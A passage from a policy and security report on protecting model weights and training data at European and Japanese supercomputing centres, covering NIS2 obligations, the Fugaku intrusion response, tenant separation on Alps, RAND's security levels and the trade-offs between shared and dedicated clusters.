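Confidential computing does not protect against a stolen account, because the thief logs in to the protected virtual machine as a legitimate user. An administrator can avoid export checks by copying the files from outside the enclave. A team worried about both threats would need to combine the two protections, but no centre described here yet offers that for a large training run.

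## What NIS2 and national law require of research supercomputing centres

Centres chose to adopt most of the protections described so far. In the EU, the law may also oblige them to manage security risks and report intrusions. NIS2, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), sets these duties for medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and each member state must put it into national law. Research supercomputing is not a listed sector, so a centre must work out whether it belongs to one that is.

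### Ways into the directive

NIS2 lists research as a sector but defines a research organisation narrowly, as one whose main goal is applied research or experimental development that it intends to exploit commercially. A centre that mostly does basic science, or supplies computing time to other people's projects, falls outside this definition. The definition also excludes educational institutions, although member states may include them, especially if they carry out critical research. That decision affects centres that belong to a university, such as IT4Innovations in the Czech Republic.

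A centre is more likely to count as a provider of data-centre services. NIS2 covers organisations that house and run computing equipment as a service, but not those that run a data centre only for their own purposes. Supplying thousands of outside researchers goes well beyond a centre's own purposes. EuroHPC JU also bought LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER, so their host centres look after another body's equipment.

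A centre might also count as a cloud provider. The directive describes cloud computing as remote, on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Supercomputer users share a pool, and the scheduler assigns them nodes without help from staff. However, somebody has to approve a grant first, and the pool cannot grow when demand rises. EuroHPC's Playground grants, which take two working days to obtain, are closer to a cloud service than grants that require six months of review.

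Central government bodies are also covered, but only if they can make certain administrative or regulatory decisions about people or companies. Supercomputing centres do not normally have this power.

How a centre comes under NIS2 affects how strictly the state supervises it. A research organisation is normally an "important" entity, which the authorities investigate only if they see signs of a breach. A large data-centre or cloud provider is an "essential" entity, which the authorities can inspect at any time.

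Governments must keep a list of the organisations covered, but the directive does not require them to publish it. They only have to tell the European Commission how many organisations are on it. Outsiders therefore usually have to infer a centre's status from the definitions, as the next paragraphs do for three centres.

### Jülich, CSC and BSC

Germany's act implementing NIS2 took effect on 6 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Germany Implements NIS2* (2025). It has separate rules for companies and the federal administration. *Fact Sheet zur NIS 2-Umsetzung*, by the German law firm GvW, explains that NIS2 applies in principle to both public and private bodies, so public ownership does not exempt Jülich. Jülich is a limited company, whereas the rules for the federal administration mainly concern authorities and bodies under public law.

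Jülich's research is probably too broad and too far from the market to make it a research organisation under NIS2. The better argument for applying NIS2 to Jülich is that it provides data-centre services, since it runs JUPITER for users across Europe. The German act lets an organisation disregard activities that are negligible compared with its business as a whole, but JUPITER would be hard to describe as negligible.

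If this reading is right, Jülich belongs to the stricter German category. According to the law firm Luther, this category includes organisations with at least 250 employees in sectors such as digital infrastructure, and Jülich has thousands. It would have had to register by 6 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New Cybersecurity Regulations in Germany* (2026). The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is the supervisor.

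The case that NIS2 covers CSC is clearer. Besides its supercomputers, CSC runs Pouta, a cloud service on which researchers start their own virtual machines. NIS2 includes clouds that serve a particular community, so CSC appears to qualify through Pouta even if LUMI is not a cloud. The duties then cover all the systems an organisation uses for its operations or services, which would include LUMI. CSC could argue for a narrower reading, because the directive acknowledges that some organisations combine covered and excluded activities and leaves guidance to the Commission.

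Finland's Cybersecurity Act has applied since April 2025. The regulator, Traficom, tells organisations to work out for themselves whether the act covers them and, if they work in several sectors, to register with each sector's supervisor. They had until 8 May 2025 to register and until 8 July to set up a procedure for managing risks. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the act can also cover a centre that would otherwise be too small if the state designates it as critical to society.

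BSC has binding security duties even without NIS2, because it is a public consortium and Spain's National Security Framework, a royal decree of 2022, applies to the whole public sector. Each body rates its systems as basic, medium or high according to the harm an incident could do. Systems rated medium or high need an audit at least every two years. Public bodies must also publish their certificates of conformity online. A team planning to train on MareNostrum 5 should check whether BSC's certificate covers that machine, and at what level, because a certificate for an administrative system would not show whether the team's checkpoints are protected.

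Spain is late in passing its law implementing NIS2. The government approved a draft in January 2025 and notified the Commission the following month (European Commission, *Anteproyecto de Ley de Coordinación y Gobernanza de la Ciberseguridad*, 2025). Spain had still not enacted the law in June 2026, when the Commission took the country to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026).

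Chambers argues that Spain's delay in passing its NIS2 law does not excuse Spanish organisations from acting, because courts and regulators should interpret existing law in line with the directive. That may be sound advice for managers, but regulators cannot fine an organisation under a directive alone. Until Spain passes its law, the National Security Framework is the firmer basis for imposing requirements on BSC.

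| Centre | Main cybersecurity law | Likely position under NIS2 | Source for the law's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jülich | German NIS2 act, since December 2025 | Probably covered, as a data-centre provider | National Law Review |
| CSC | Finnish Cybersecurity Act, since April 2025 | Very probably covered, as a cloud provider | Traficom |
| BSC | National Security Framework, since 2022 | National law not enacted as of June 2026 | Brussels Signal |

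EuroHPC JU comes under a separate 2023 regulation for EU bodies. When it owns a machine that a national centre operates, the two presumably have to agree by contract who is responsible for what.

### The duties

Covered organisations must take security measures in proportion to their risks. The minimum topics listed in NIS2 include incident handling, backups, supplier security, fixing vulnerabilities, encryption, access control and, "where appropriate", multi-factor authentication. Germany planned to copy this list into its own law, with stricter expectations for the more important organisations, according to an early draft published by the Bundesrat (2024).

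The clause on multi-factor authentication could have the greatest effect on the centres in this comparison. A regulator could reasonably ask why users on most LUMI projects apparently still log in without a second factor. CSC could answer that LUMI is moving to the federation platform, which requires a second factor.

The duty to plan for backups and recovery would probably change less, because it concerns keeping the service running. A centre can meet it with good backups of its own systems while telling users to copy their own checkpoints.

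An organisation's top managers must approve the security measures, supervise them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable for failures, although national rules on the liability of public bodies and officials still apply. A director who has to sign off on the risks may find it harder to delay separating a public web page from the management network.

Organisations must report a significant incident in stages:

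- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, they send an early warning that states whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected.
- Within 72 hours, they send a fuller notification with a first assessment of how serious it is.
- Within one month of that notification, they send a final report on the cause, the damage and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, they send a progress report instead, and the final report is due a month after they have dealt with it.

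National law must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are 7 million euros or 1.4%. Member states can decide whether to fine public administration bodies.

### The Fugaku response under these deadlines

NIS2 does not apply in Japan, but RIKEN published a timeline of its response to the Fugaku intrusion that is detailed enough to compare with the directive's deadlines. The table counts time from 16:33 on Friday 13 November, when, according to GameBusiness.jp, RIKEN confirmed the intrusion. It treats the education ministry as the authority that receives the reports.

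| NIS2 step | Deadline | What RIKEN did |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Saturday 14 November, 16:33 | Told the ministry on Friday at 20:59 |
| Notification | Monday 16 November, 16:33 | Published its first report on Monday |
| Warning to users | "Without undue delay" | Told other HPCI institutions on Sunday at 10:51 and users at 16:18 |
| Final report | 16 December, if the notification came at the deadline | Gave its third account on 3 December |

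RIKEN would have met the first deadline with more than 19 hours to spare. The start of the reporting period is less clear, because RIKEN and its contractor had detected suspicious traffic on Thursday. If that had counted as awareness, the early warning would have been due on Friday, possibly before RIKEN had confirmed anything. A reasonable regulator would allow some time to investigate an alarm, but an organisation should not get a later deadline by investigating slowly.

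NIS2's staged reports would have suited this case, because RIKEN changed its account of the cause after 16 November. RIKEN could have given a provisional cause in the notification and corrected it in the final report, although its investigation committee might well need longer than the month allowed for that report.

The most harmful delay was in warning the centres whose machines the 430 collected keys might open, and the deadlines would not have prevented it. NIS2 sets no number of hours for warning users or other centres, so RIKEN could have met every fixed deadline and still waited until Sunday to tell them.

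An authority that receives an early warning can pass it on, and NIS2 gives each country a contact point for cross-border incidents. This route might be faster than the one in May 2020, when Jülich's warning reached Edinburgh through Cray's offices, but only if the affected centre mentions the stolen keys in its first report and someone recognises which other centres they give access to. NIS2 also does not bind Britain, which left the EU in January 2020.

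RIKEN also had to report the exposure of users' personal data. It told Japan's data protection authority on Monday at 17:55, about 73 hours after confirming the intrusion on Friday. Japanese rules call for a first report within roughly three to five days, so RIKEN reported in time. The EU's data protection law allows 72 hours from when an organisation learns that personal data are affected, which for RIKEN may have been later than Friday.

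### The Commission's proposals

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed changes meant to simplify NIS2 in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *NIS 2 Directive*, a summary by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists two that could affect supercomputing centres. Organisations could use EU cybersecurity certificates to show that they comply, and governments would have to plan the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

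Certificates that cover the supercomputer itself could save a centre from answering the same questions separately for its regulator, for EuroHPC JU and for its industrial customers. Quantum-resistant encryption matters less for unreleased weights than for medical records. Someone who records an encrypted checkpoint transfer today might be able to decrypt it in ten years, but the model will be long out of date by then.

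An earlier Commission proposal from November 2025 would give organisations one place to file reports required by several EU laws. A centre in RIKEN's position could then report the intrusion and the exposure of personal data together. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) marks the proposed changes in the text of NIS2.

In August 2026, the January package was still at an early stage in the Parliament and the Council, according to Hannes Snellman. Parliament's industry committee plans to vote on the accompanying revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act in January 2027, and the full Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). Member states would have a year after final approval to put the NIS2 changes into national law, according to the National Law Review. New duties for centres therefore seem unlikely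 before 2028.

### Japan's rules for public research bodies

Japan's government issues common cybersecurity standards for ministries and the public agencies they oversee. RIKEN and AIST are such agencies, so their own security rules must match the standards. RIKEN's *Standards for Information Security have been updated* (2025) announced a revision in August 2025, fifteen months before the intrusion. The government standards do not bind national universities in the same way, although several universities run HPCI machines. A company operates ABCI for AIST, so the standards presumably apply to the company through its contract with AIST.

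The government enforces these standards through audits and supervision of the agencies rather than fines. This makes sense for a publicly funded body, since a fine would mostly move money from one part of the state to another. But auditors checking against general standards can still miss a combination of settings like the one that let the intruders into Fugaku.

In May 2025, Japan also passed legislation on active cyber defence, which takes effect in stages until 2027. It lets the government analyse some communications data for signs of attacks, and lets the police and armed forces disable computers that attackers are using. Operators of core infrastructure, such as electricity, railways and telecommunications, must report intrusions. Research computing is not one of these sectors, so this duty would not have applied to Fugaku merely because it is a supercomputer. Researchers could still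 benefit if the government uses its powers to warn centres early or disable attackers' servers.

The official response to the Fugaku intrusion has so far been mainly repairs and reviews. The measures RIKEN reported on 3 December concern Fugaku and RIKEN's own organisation, so they do not bind the universities whose machines might be accessible with the stolen keys.

Common rules would become more useful if Japan links its machines more closely, because an intruder at the least secure centre might then have more ways to reach the others. In slides that the University of Tokyo published in June 2025, Atsuko Takefusa of the National Institute of Informatics described plans to exchange jobs and data efficiently between Fugaku's successor, other large supercomputers and commercial clouds.

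### ISO 27001 and NIST's overlay

Many organisations, including computing centres, also use ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The organisation decides which activities to include, assesses their risks, chooses controls and keeps reviewing them. An outside auditor can certify that it does so, normally for three years with yearly checks.

An ISO 27001 certificate covers only the activities the organisation has included, so one for a data-centre building would not show that anybody had examined the supercomputer's file permissions. In its 2021 security white paper, RIKEN described its process for Fugaku as modelled on an information security management system, the kind of system ISO 27001 defines. Unlike certification, following this model does not require an outside auditor.

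NIST's Special Publication 800-234, the 2026 follow-up by Guo, Licata and colleagues, is much closer to the practical problems of a supercomputer. Its controls start from NIST's general catalogue for systems of moderate risk. ISO 27001 requires regular reviews, and an auditor could use the NIST guidance as a detailed checklist of what to look for on a supercomputer.

### Model weights as ordinary data

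NIS2 treats any event that compromises the confidentiality or integrity of stored data as an incident. This includes theft of model weights or tampering with them, although the directive does not mention weights. A centre has to report only significant incidents, broadly those that could severely disrupt its service, cause it serious financial loss or do considerable damage to others.

Under that general test, the theft of weights that a team plans to publish next month might not be significant, because the machine keeps running and nobody loses much. Stealing a company's private model could be significant, and so could altering a model that thousands of people will download.

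A Commission regulation of October 2024 sets a lower reporting threshold for cloud and data-centre providers. They must report an incident if a suspected malicious act has compromised data connected with their service, regardless of the data's value. If CSC counts as a cloud provider, it would probably have to report any checkpoint theft it detected, even if the model was open.

The same regulation requires these providers to classify their assets by how much protection they need, match login security to that classification, and separate administrative traffic from other traffic. The last requirement is directly relevant to the weakness at Fugaku. Classification is probably the best way for a team to get better protection for its weights. A centre cannot see from a directory listing which files are an unreleased model, so the team has to tell it, ideally in the application for computing time.

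The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect these models adequately against cyberattacks, and a recital suggests securing the weights, servers and datasets. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, just under two thirds of the threshold. A somewhat larger national model would cross it. The duty would then fall on the model's developer, who would need to contract with the centre for suitable protection.

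## Apertus on Switzerland's Alps and the choice between shared and dedicated clusters

A team that needs stronger protection for its weights can negotiate with a shared centre or train on its own cluster. Apertus shows how far a shared centre will adapt its machine for one project. CSCS changed the storage, containers and scheduling on Alps to make the training run fast and stable. Its engineers' published account does not discuss keeping the weights secret.

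### Adapting Alps for one long run

Alps has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a processor and a GPU. The Apertus run used up to 4,096 of them, or 38%.

The main storage problem was that other users' work on the same file system slowed the training unpredictably. Coles and colleagues moved the 63 terabytes of training data to faster flash storage, kept the checkpoints on hard disks, and put temporary program files in each node's own memory. They chose where to store files based on how programs read and write them, so file permissions presumably remained the main barrier between the checkpoints and other users.

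Container images of about 20 gigabytes loaded slowly when many nodes needed them at once, so the engineers spread each file over several storage servers. Reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model learns from scores given to its answers, caused more trouble because it needed software so new that the team had to add patches the developers had not yet released. Building one image could take ten hours. A delayed package mirror could not have supplied these patches, so somebody would have had to review them by hand.

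CSCS also gave the run its own priority in the queue and longer time limits, and it moved nodes from other platforms to help the team meet its release deadline. Linux was leaving copies of files in GPU memory and training jobs were running out of memory, so a script checked before each job that at least 90% of a node's GPU memory was free.

### Virtual clusters on Alps

CSCS divides Alps into virtual clusters (vClusters). Gamboni (2023), in *Journey in slingshot HSN segmentation using VLANs*, described the goal as platforms with their own login systems, networks and security zones. Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess (2025), in *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure*, counted 16 vClusters. The machine-learning platform had about 1,300 of the 2,688 GH200 nodes.

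To create a virtual cluster, administrators label a group of nodes and start them with a minimal operating system. Software then automatically installs the services named in a written list, such as a scheduler, a login service and access to storage. Engineers may change a running cluster only by editing this list, and a colleague reviews each edit before the software applies it.

This method records every approved change. It also lets CSCS install many updates in stages without taking the machine out of service, which should shorten the wait for security fixes. But someone who took over the installation software could put malicious code on thousands of nodes.

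According to CSCS's *Alps Infrastructure*, virtual clusters can meet users' specific needs while maintaining confidentiality. How well they do so depends on the network, the storage and the management system:

- Network switches can block traffic between virtual clusters, but CSCS uses this separation only "when necessary", as Martinasso and colleagues put it.
- Lustre does not easily separate tenants, the organisations that run their own platforms on Alps. CSCS can show each virtual cluster a different directory of the same file system or give a tenant its own storage.
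- A single management system starts and configures nodes throughout Alps.

The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), which runs large physics facilities, has its own part of Alps, the most strongly separated on the machine. Martinasso (2025) explains in *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) with Strong Tenant Separation on a Supercomputer* that PSI has a separate network with its own security rules, 10 petabytes of dedicated disk storage, and root access to its compute nodes. Two teams worked on the project over three years.

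Even PSI is not allowed to use the main management software, because its commands can affect all of Alps. PSI instead uses a simpler tool that checks whether each command applies to PSI's own nodes. This protects other tenants from PSI, but someone who broke into the management system could presumably reach every tenant's nodes, including PSI's. At Fugaku, intruders obtained an administrator key with roughly this kind of access.

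HPE, which built Alps, offers its own feature for separating tenants. HPE's *Multi-Tenancy Support* describes it as an early version for cases where "the tenants are not considered to have malicious intent". In May 2025 CSCS still listed part of this feature as future work, so Alps may not depend on it.

HPE has built stronger separation elsewhere. *Dynamic Network Perimeterization* (Walker, Khalsa et al., 2025) describes a machine with more than 10,000 nodes for both scientific and classified work. HPE spread it over two data centres, each with its own file systems, and used six separate management systems. Users cannot see the jobs or data of anyone with a higher security clearance. An academic centre could copy this design, but it would need more equipment and administrators.

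A virtual cluster also doesn't separate its users from one another. The boundary around the machine-learning platform can keep climate scientists away from Apertus, but not the other machine-learning teams that use the same platform.

### Does open release make secrecy unnecessary?

The Apertus team had little to keep secret. CSCS displayed the training run's progress on screens around the offices, and the team later published its training recipe along with the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that protecting particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

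Until the release, however, the team could have delayed or cancelled publication if late tests had shown that the model repeated personal data or gave dangerous advice. A thief who posted a checkpoint online would have removed that option. This is a good reason to protect even a model that its developers intend to release, although for most national models the harm would probably be modest.

Giving partners early access creates a similar risk, since model weights can then leak without anyone breaking into a training cluster. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy soon circulated publicly. The following year, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models.

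Open release does not prevent tampering either. RAND's study covers theft but not model integrity, so a team cannot rely on its advice alone. Once the model is public, its users also need a trustworthy hash to check their copies.

The same machine may also train models that are never meant for release. Martinasso lists training on sensitive or private datasets among the emerging uses of separate partitions on Alps. Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2025) name confidentiality and misuse as new problems that machine learning brings to public centres in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX*, and add that these centres have tighter resources than leading commercial ones. A centre that designs its security around open models will not adequately protect private ones.

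Such a customer may also want to keep its methods secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an outsider can pick up some of this know-how from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. If secrecy matters to the customer, progress displays around the office would be a bad idea.

### Norway's library, India and the EU's gigafactories

Norway's National Library prepares its training data on its own equipment and trains on Olivia, a shared national supercomputer with 448 GPUs. Mellor (2026), in *Norway's 2 petabytes of Huawei flash storage and LLM training*, describes the library's equipment as an NVIDIA server, a cluster with 384 processor cores, and 2 petabytes of flash storage. Staff clean and deduplicate the texts there before sending them to Olivia.

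With this arrangement, the library never has to open its digital archive to Olivia's users. But the prepared data still go to the shared machine, and anyone who copied them could turn the tokens back into readable text. The training data may be more sensitive than the weights, because the library has an agreement with Norwegian newspapers to train on copyrighted articles, which it says no private company has. The library has also not decided who will control access to the model, so it cannot assume that a full release will make secrecy unnecessary.

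The library's storage comes from Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment several European governments restrict in mobile networks. An organisation that buys its own cluster also has to judge its suppliers, though the use of Huawei storage is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the data.

Other governments are paying for capacity meant mainly for AI. In April 2025 India chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a national model and promised it 4,096 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for six months, through a programme that uses commercial data centres. The largest Apertus run used the same number of GPUs. The European Commission wants up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

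A gigafactory would have fewer kinds of users than LUMI, but many companies and research groups would presumably share it. They would still need separate logins, storage and networks, and as competitors they would have more reason to spy on one another than climate scientists do. Only a cluster reserved for a single team avoids the risk of users spying on one another and the need to keep them separate.

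| | Machine-learning platform on Alps | PSI's part of Alps | National Library and Olivia | Cluster for one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Swiss AI researchers | About 90 research groups | Library staff, then Olivia's other users too | The team |
| Internet exposure | Logins from outside, outgoing connections | PSI sets the rules | Olivia accepts outside users, library cluster not described | As little as the team can work with |
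| Staff | About 100 engineers for all of Alps | PSI's team, with support from CSCS | Library staff and Sigma2 | The team's own, or a contractor's |
| Cost | Shared between platforms | Shared site, dedicated storage | Own preparation cluster, shared training | The whole cluster, even when idle |
| Published security measures | One-day login certificates, network separation where needed | Own network and storage, limited management rights | None in Mellor's account | Up to the owner |
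| Source | Martinasso and colleagues, CSCS | Martinasso, PSI's *Merlin-7* | Mellor | – |

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for model weights after interviewing more than 30 experts. For each level, it describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and lists measures that would probably be needed. The levels are cumulative, so a system at level 3 also needs everything in levels 1 and 2.

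| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, regular updates |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, software that makes copying harder, a programme against insider threats |
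| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

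RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. In March 2026 a task force that includes security staff from several AI companies published a first draft of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It would keep the weights in sealed-off areas of an isolated network, where only signed code can run and a physical limit on outgoing data makes theft too slow. Each area must be inside a single facility, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks.

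Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites, which some European researchers hope to do with public supercomputers. Their draft covers tampering and poisoned training data as well as theft. It is mainly meant to protect AI systems that can automate AI research, so it goes far beyond what a model like Apertus needs.

### Where the centres stand

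RAND wrote its levels for AI companies and did not rate supercomputing centres, so any placement is an estimate from published measures.

An ordinary shared centre is at about level 1, and some fall short of it. Level 1 includes multi-factor authentication, but the SSH guides for MareNostrum 5, ABCI and most LUMI projects mention no second factor. The intruders of May 2020 relied heavily on stolen keys without passphrases, which suggests that many centres were below level 2 at the time. Alps requires a second factor and probably meets parts of level 2. But level 2 calls for monitoring copies of the weights and keeping them off laptops, and a centre that lets users download their own files can hardly enforce this.

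Sharing itself becomes an obstacle at Level 3, because RAND asks for dedicated devices to store the weights. A reserved partition with its own storage, like PSI's, could meet that requirement. It would still depend on the common management system, and researchers would have to stop reading the weight files directly with their own code, which most now do every day.

An enclave like FRIDGE's is probably between levels 2 and 3, because only a contract keeps the host's administrators out. Confidential computing would add one of the measures for level 4, but wouldn't bring the whole system to that level. The evidence is limited, since nobody has reported a large training run in such an enclave.

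A dedicated cluster could be anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on how its owner runs it. The owner can patch immediately, block internet access and restrict logins without disrupting anyone else's work. If the owner does none of these things, the cluster may be less secure than Alps.

National models are also harder to protect by limiting outgoing data, because they are smaller than the models RAND had in mind. RAND assumed that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice. CSCS's external connection of 400 gigabits per second could in principle transfer Apertus's 150 gigabytes in three seconds. To make the theft take a year, CSCS would have to limit outgoing data to about 38 kilobits per second. It could not operate under such a limit, because its users need to download their results.

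### The case against a dedicated cluster

The most obvious objection to a dedicated cluster is cost. A cluster of 4,096 GPUs provides about 36 million GPU hours a year, and the main Apertus run used just over 6 million. The cluster would be idle for most of the year unless the owner found other work for it. At ABCI's discounted price of about 1.65 dollars per GPU hour, 6 million hours would cost about 10 million dollars and a full year about 59 million, though these are rough estimates because ABCI has different GPUs. The owner could recover some of the money by renting out the idle time, but the cluster would then be shared.

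A dedicated cluster also needs its own specialists. About 100 engineers work on Alps, including separate teams for security and for user identities, and they serve every platform on the machine. A ministry or startup that buys a cluster has to hire such people or rely on a contractor, and a small team may have nobody on duty when an intrusion begins outside working hours.

A cluster with only one model on it is a more obvious target than a shared cluster, but only slightly, because funders already publish which machine each project uses.

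Private ownership has not kept intruders out of well-funded companies. RAND lists severe breaches at Google and Microsoft, in which attackers reached or stole source code. The New York Times reported in 2024 that someone had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, though not the systems where it builds its models. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Someone could steal those weights without access to the cluster.

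A dedicated cluster would not necessarily have prevented an intrusion like the one at Fugaku either, because the cluster's owner could make the same mistake with a public status page. But it would have been much safer in May 2020, as long as its staff had not left their keys on other machines.

For most national models, a temporary reserved partition seems better than a separate cluster. The team would get its own nodes, storage and logins for the months of the run, and the centre could then wipe the nodes and return them to other users. CSCS has already done most of the design work for PSI and had found two more partners by May 2025. The centre would still have to protect the management system, because whoever controls it can reach every partition.
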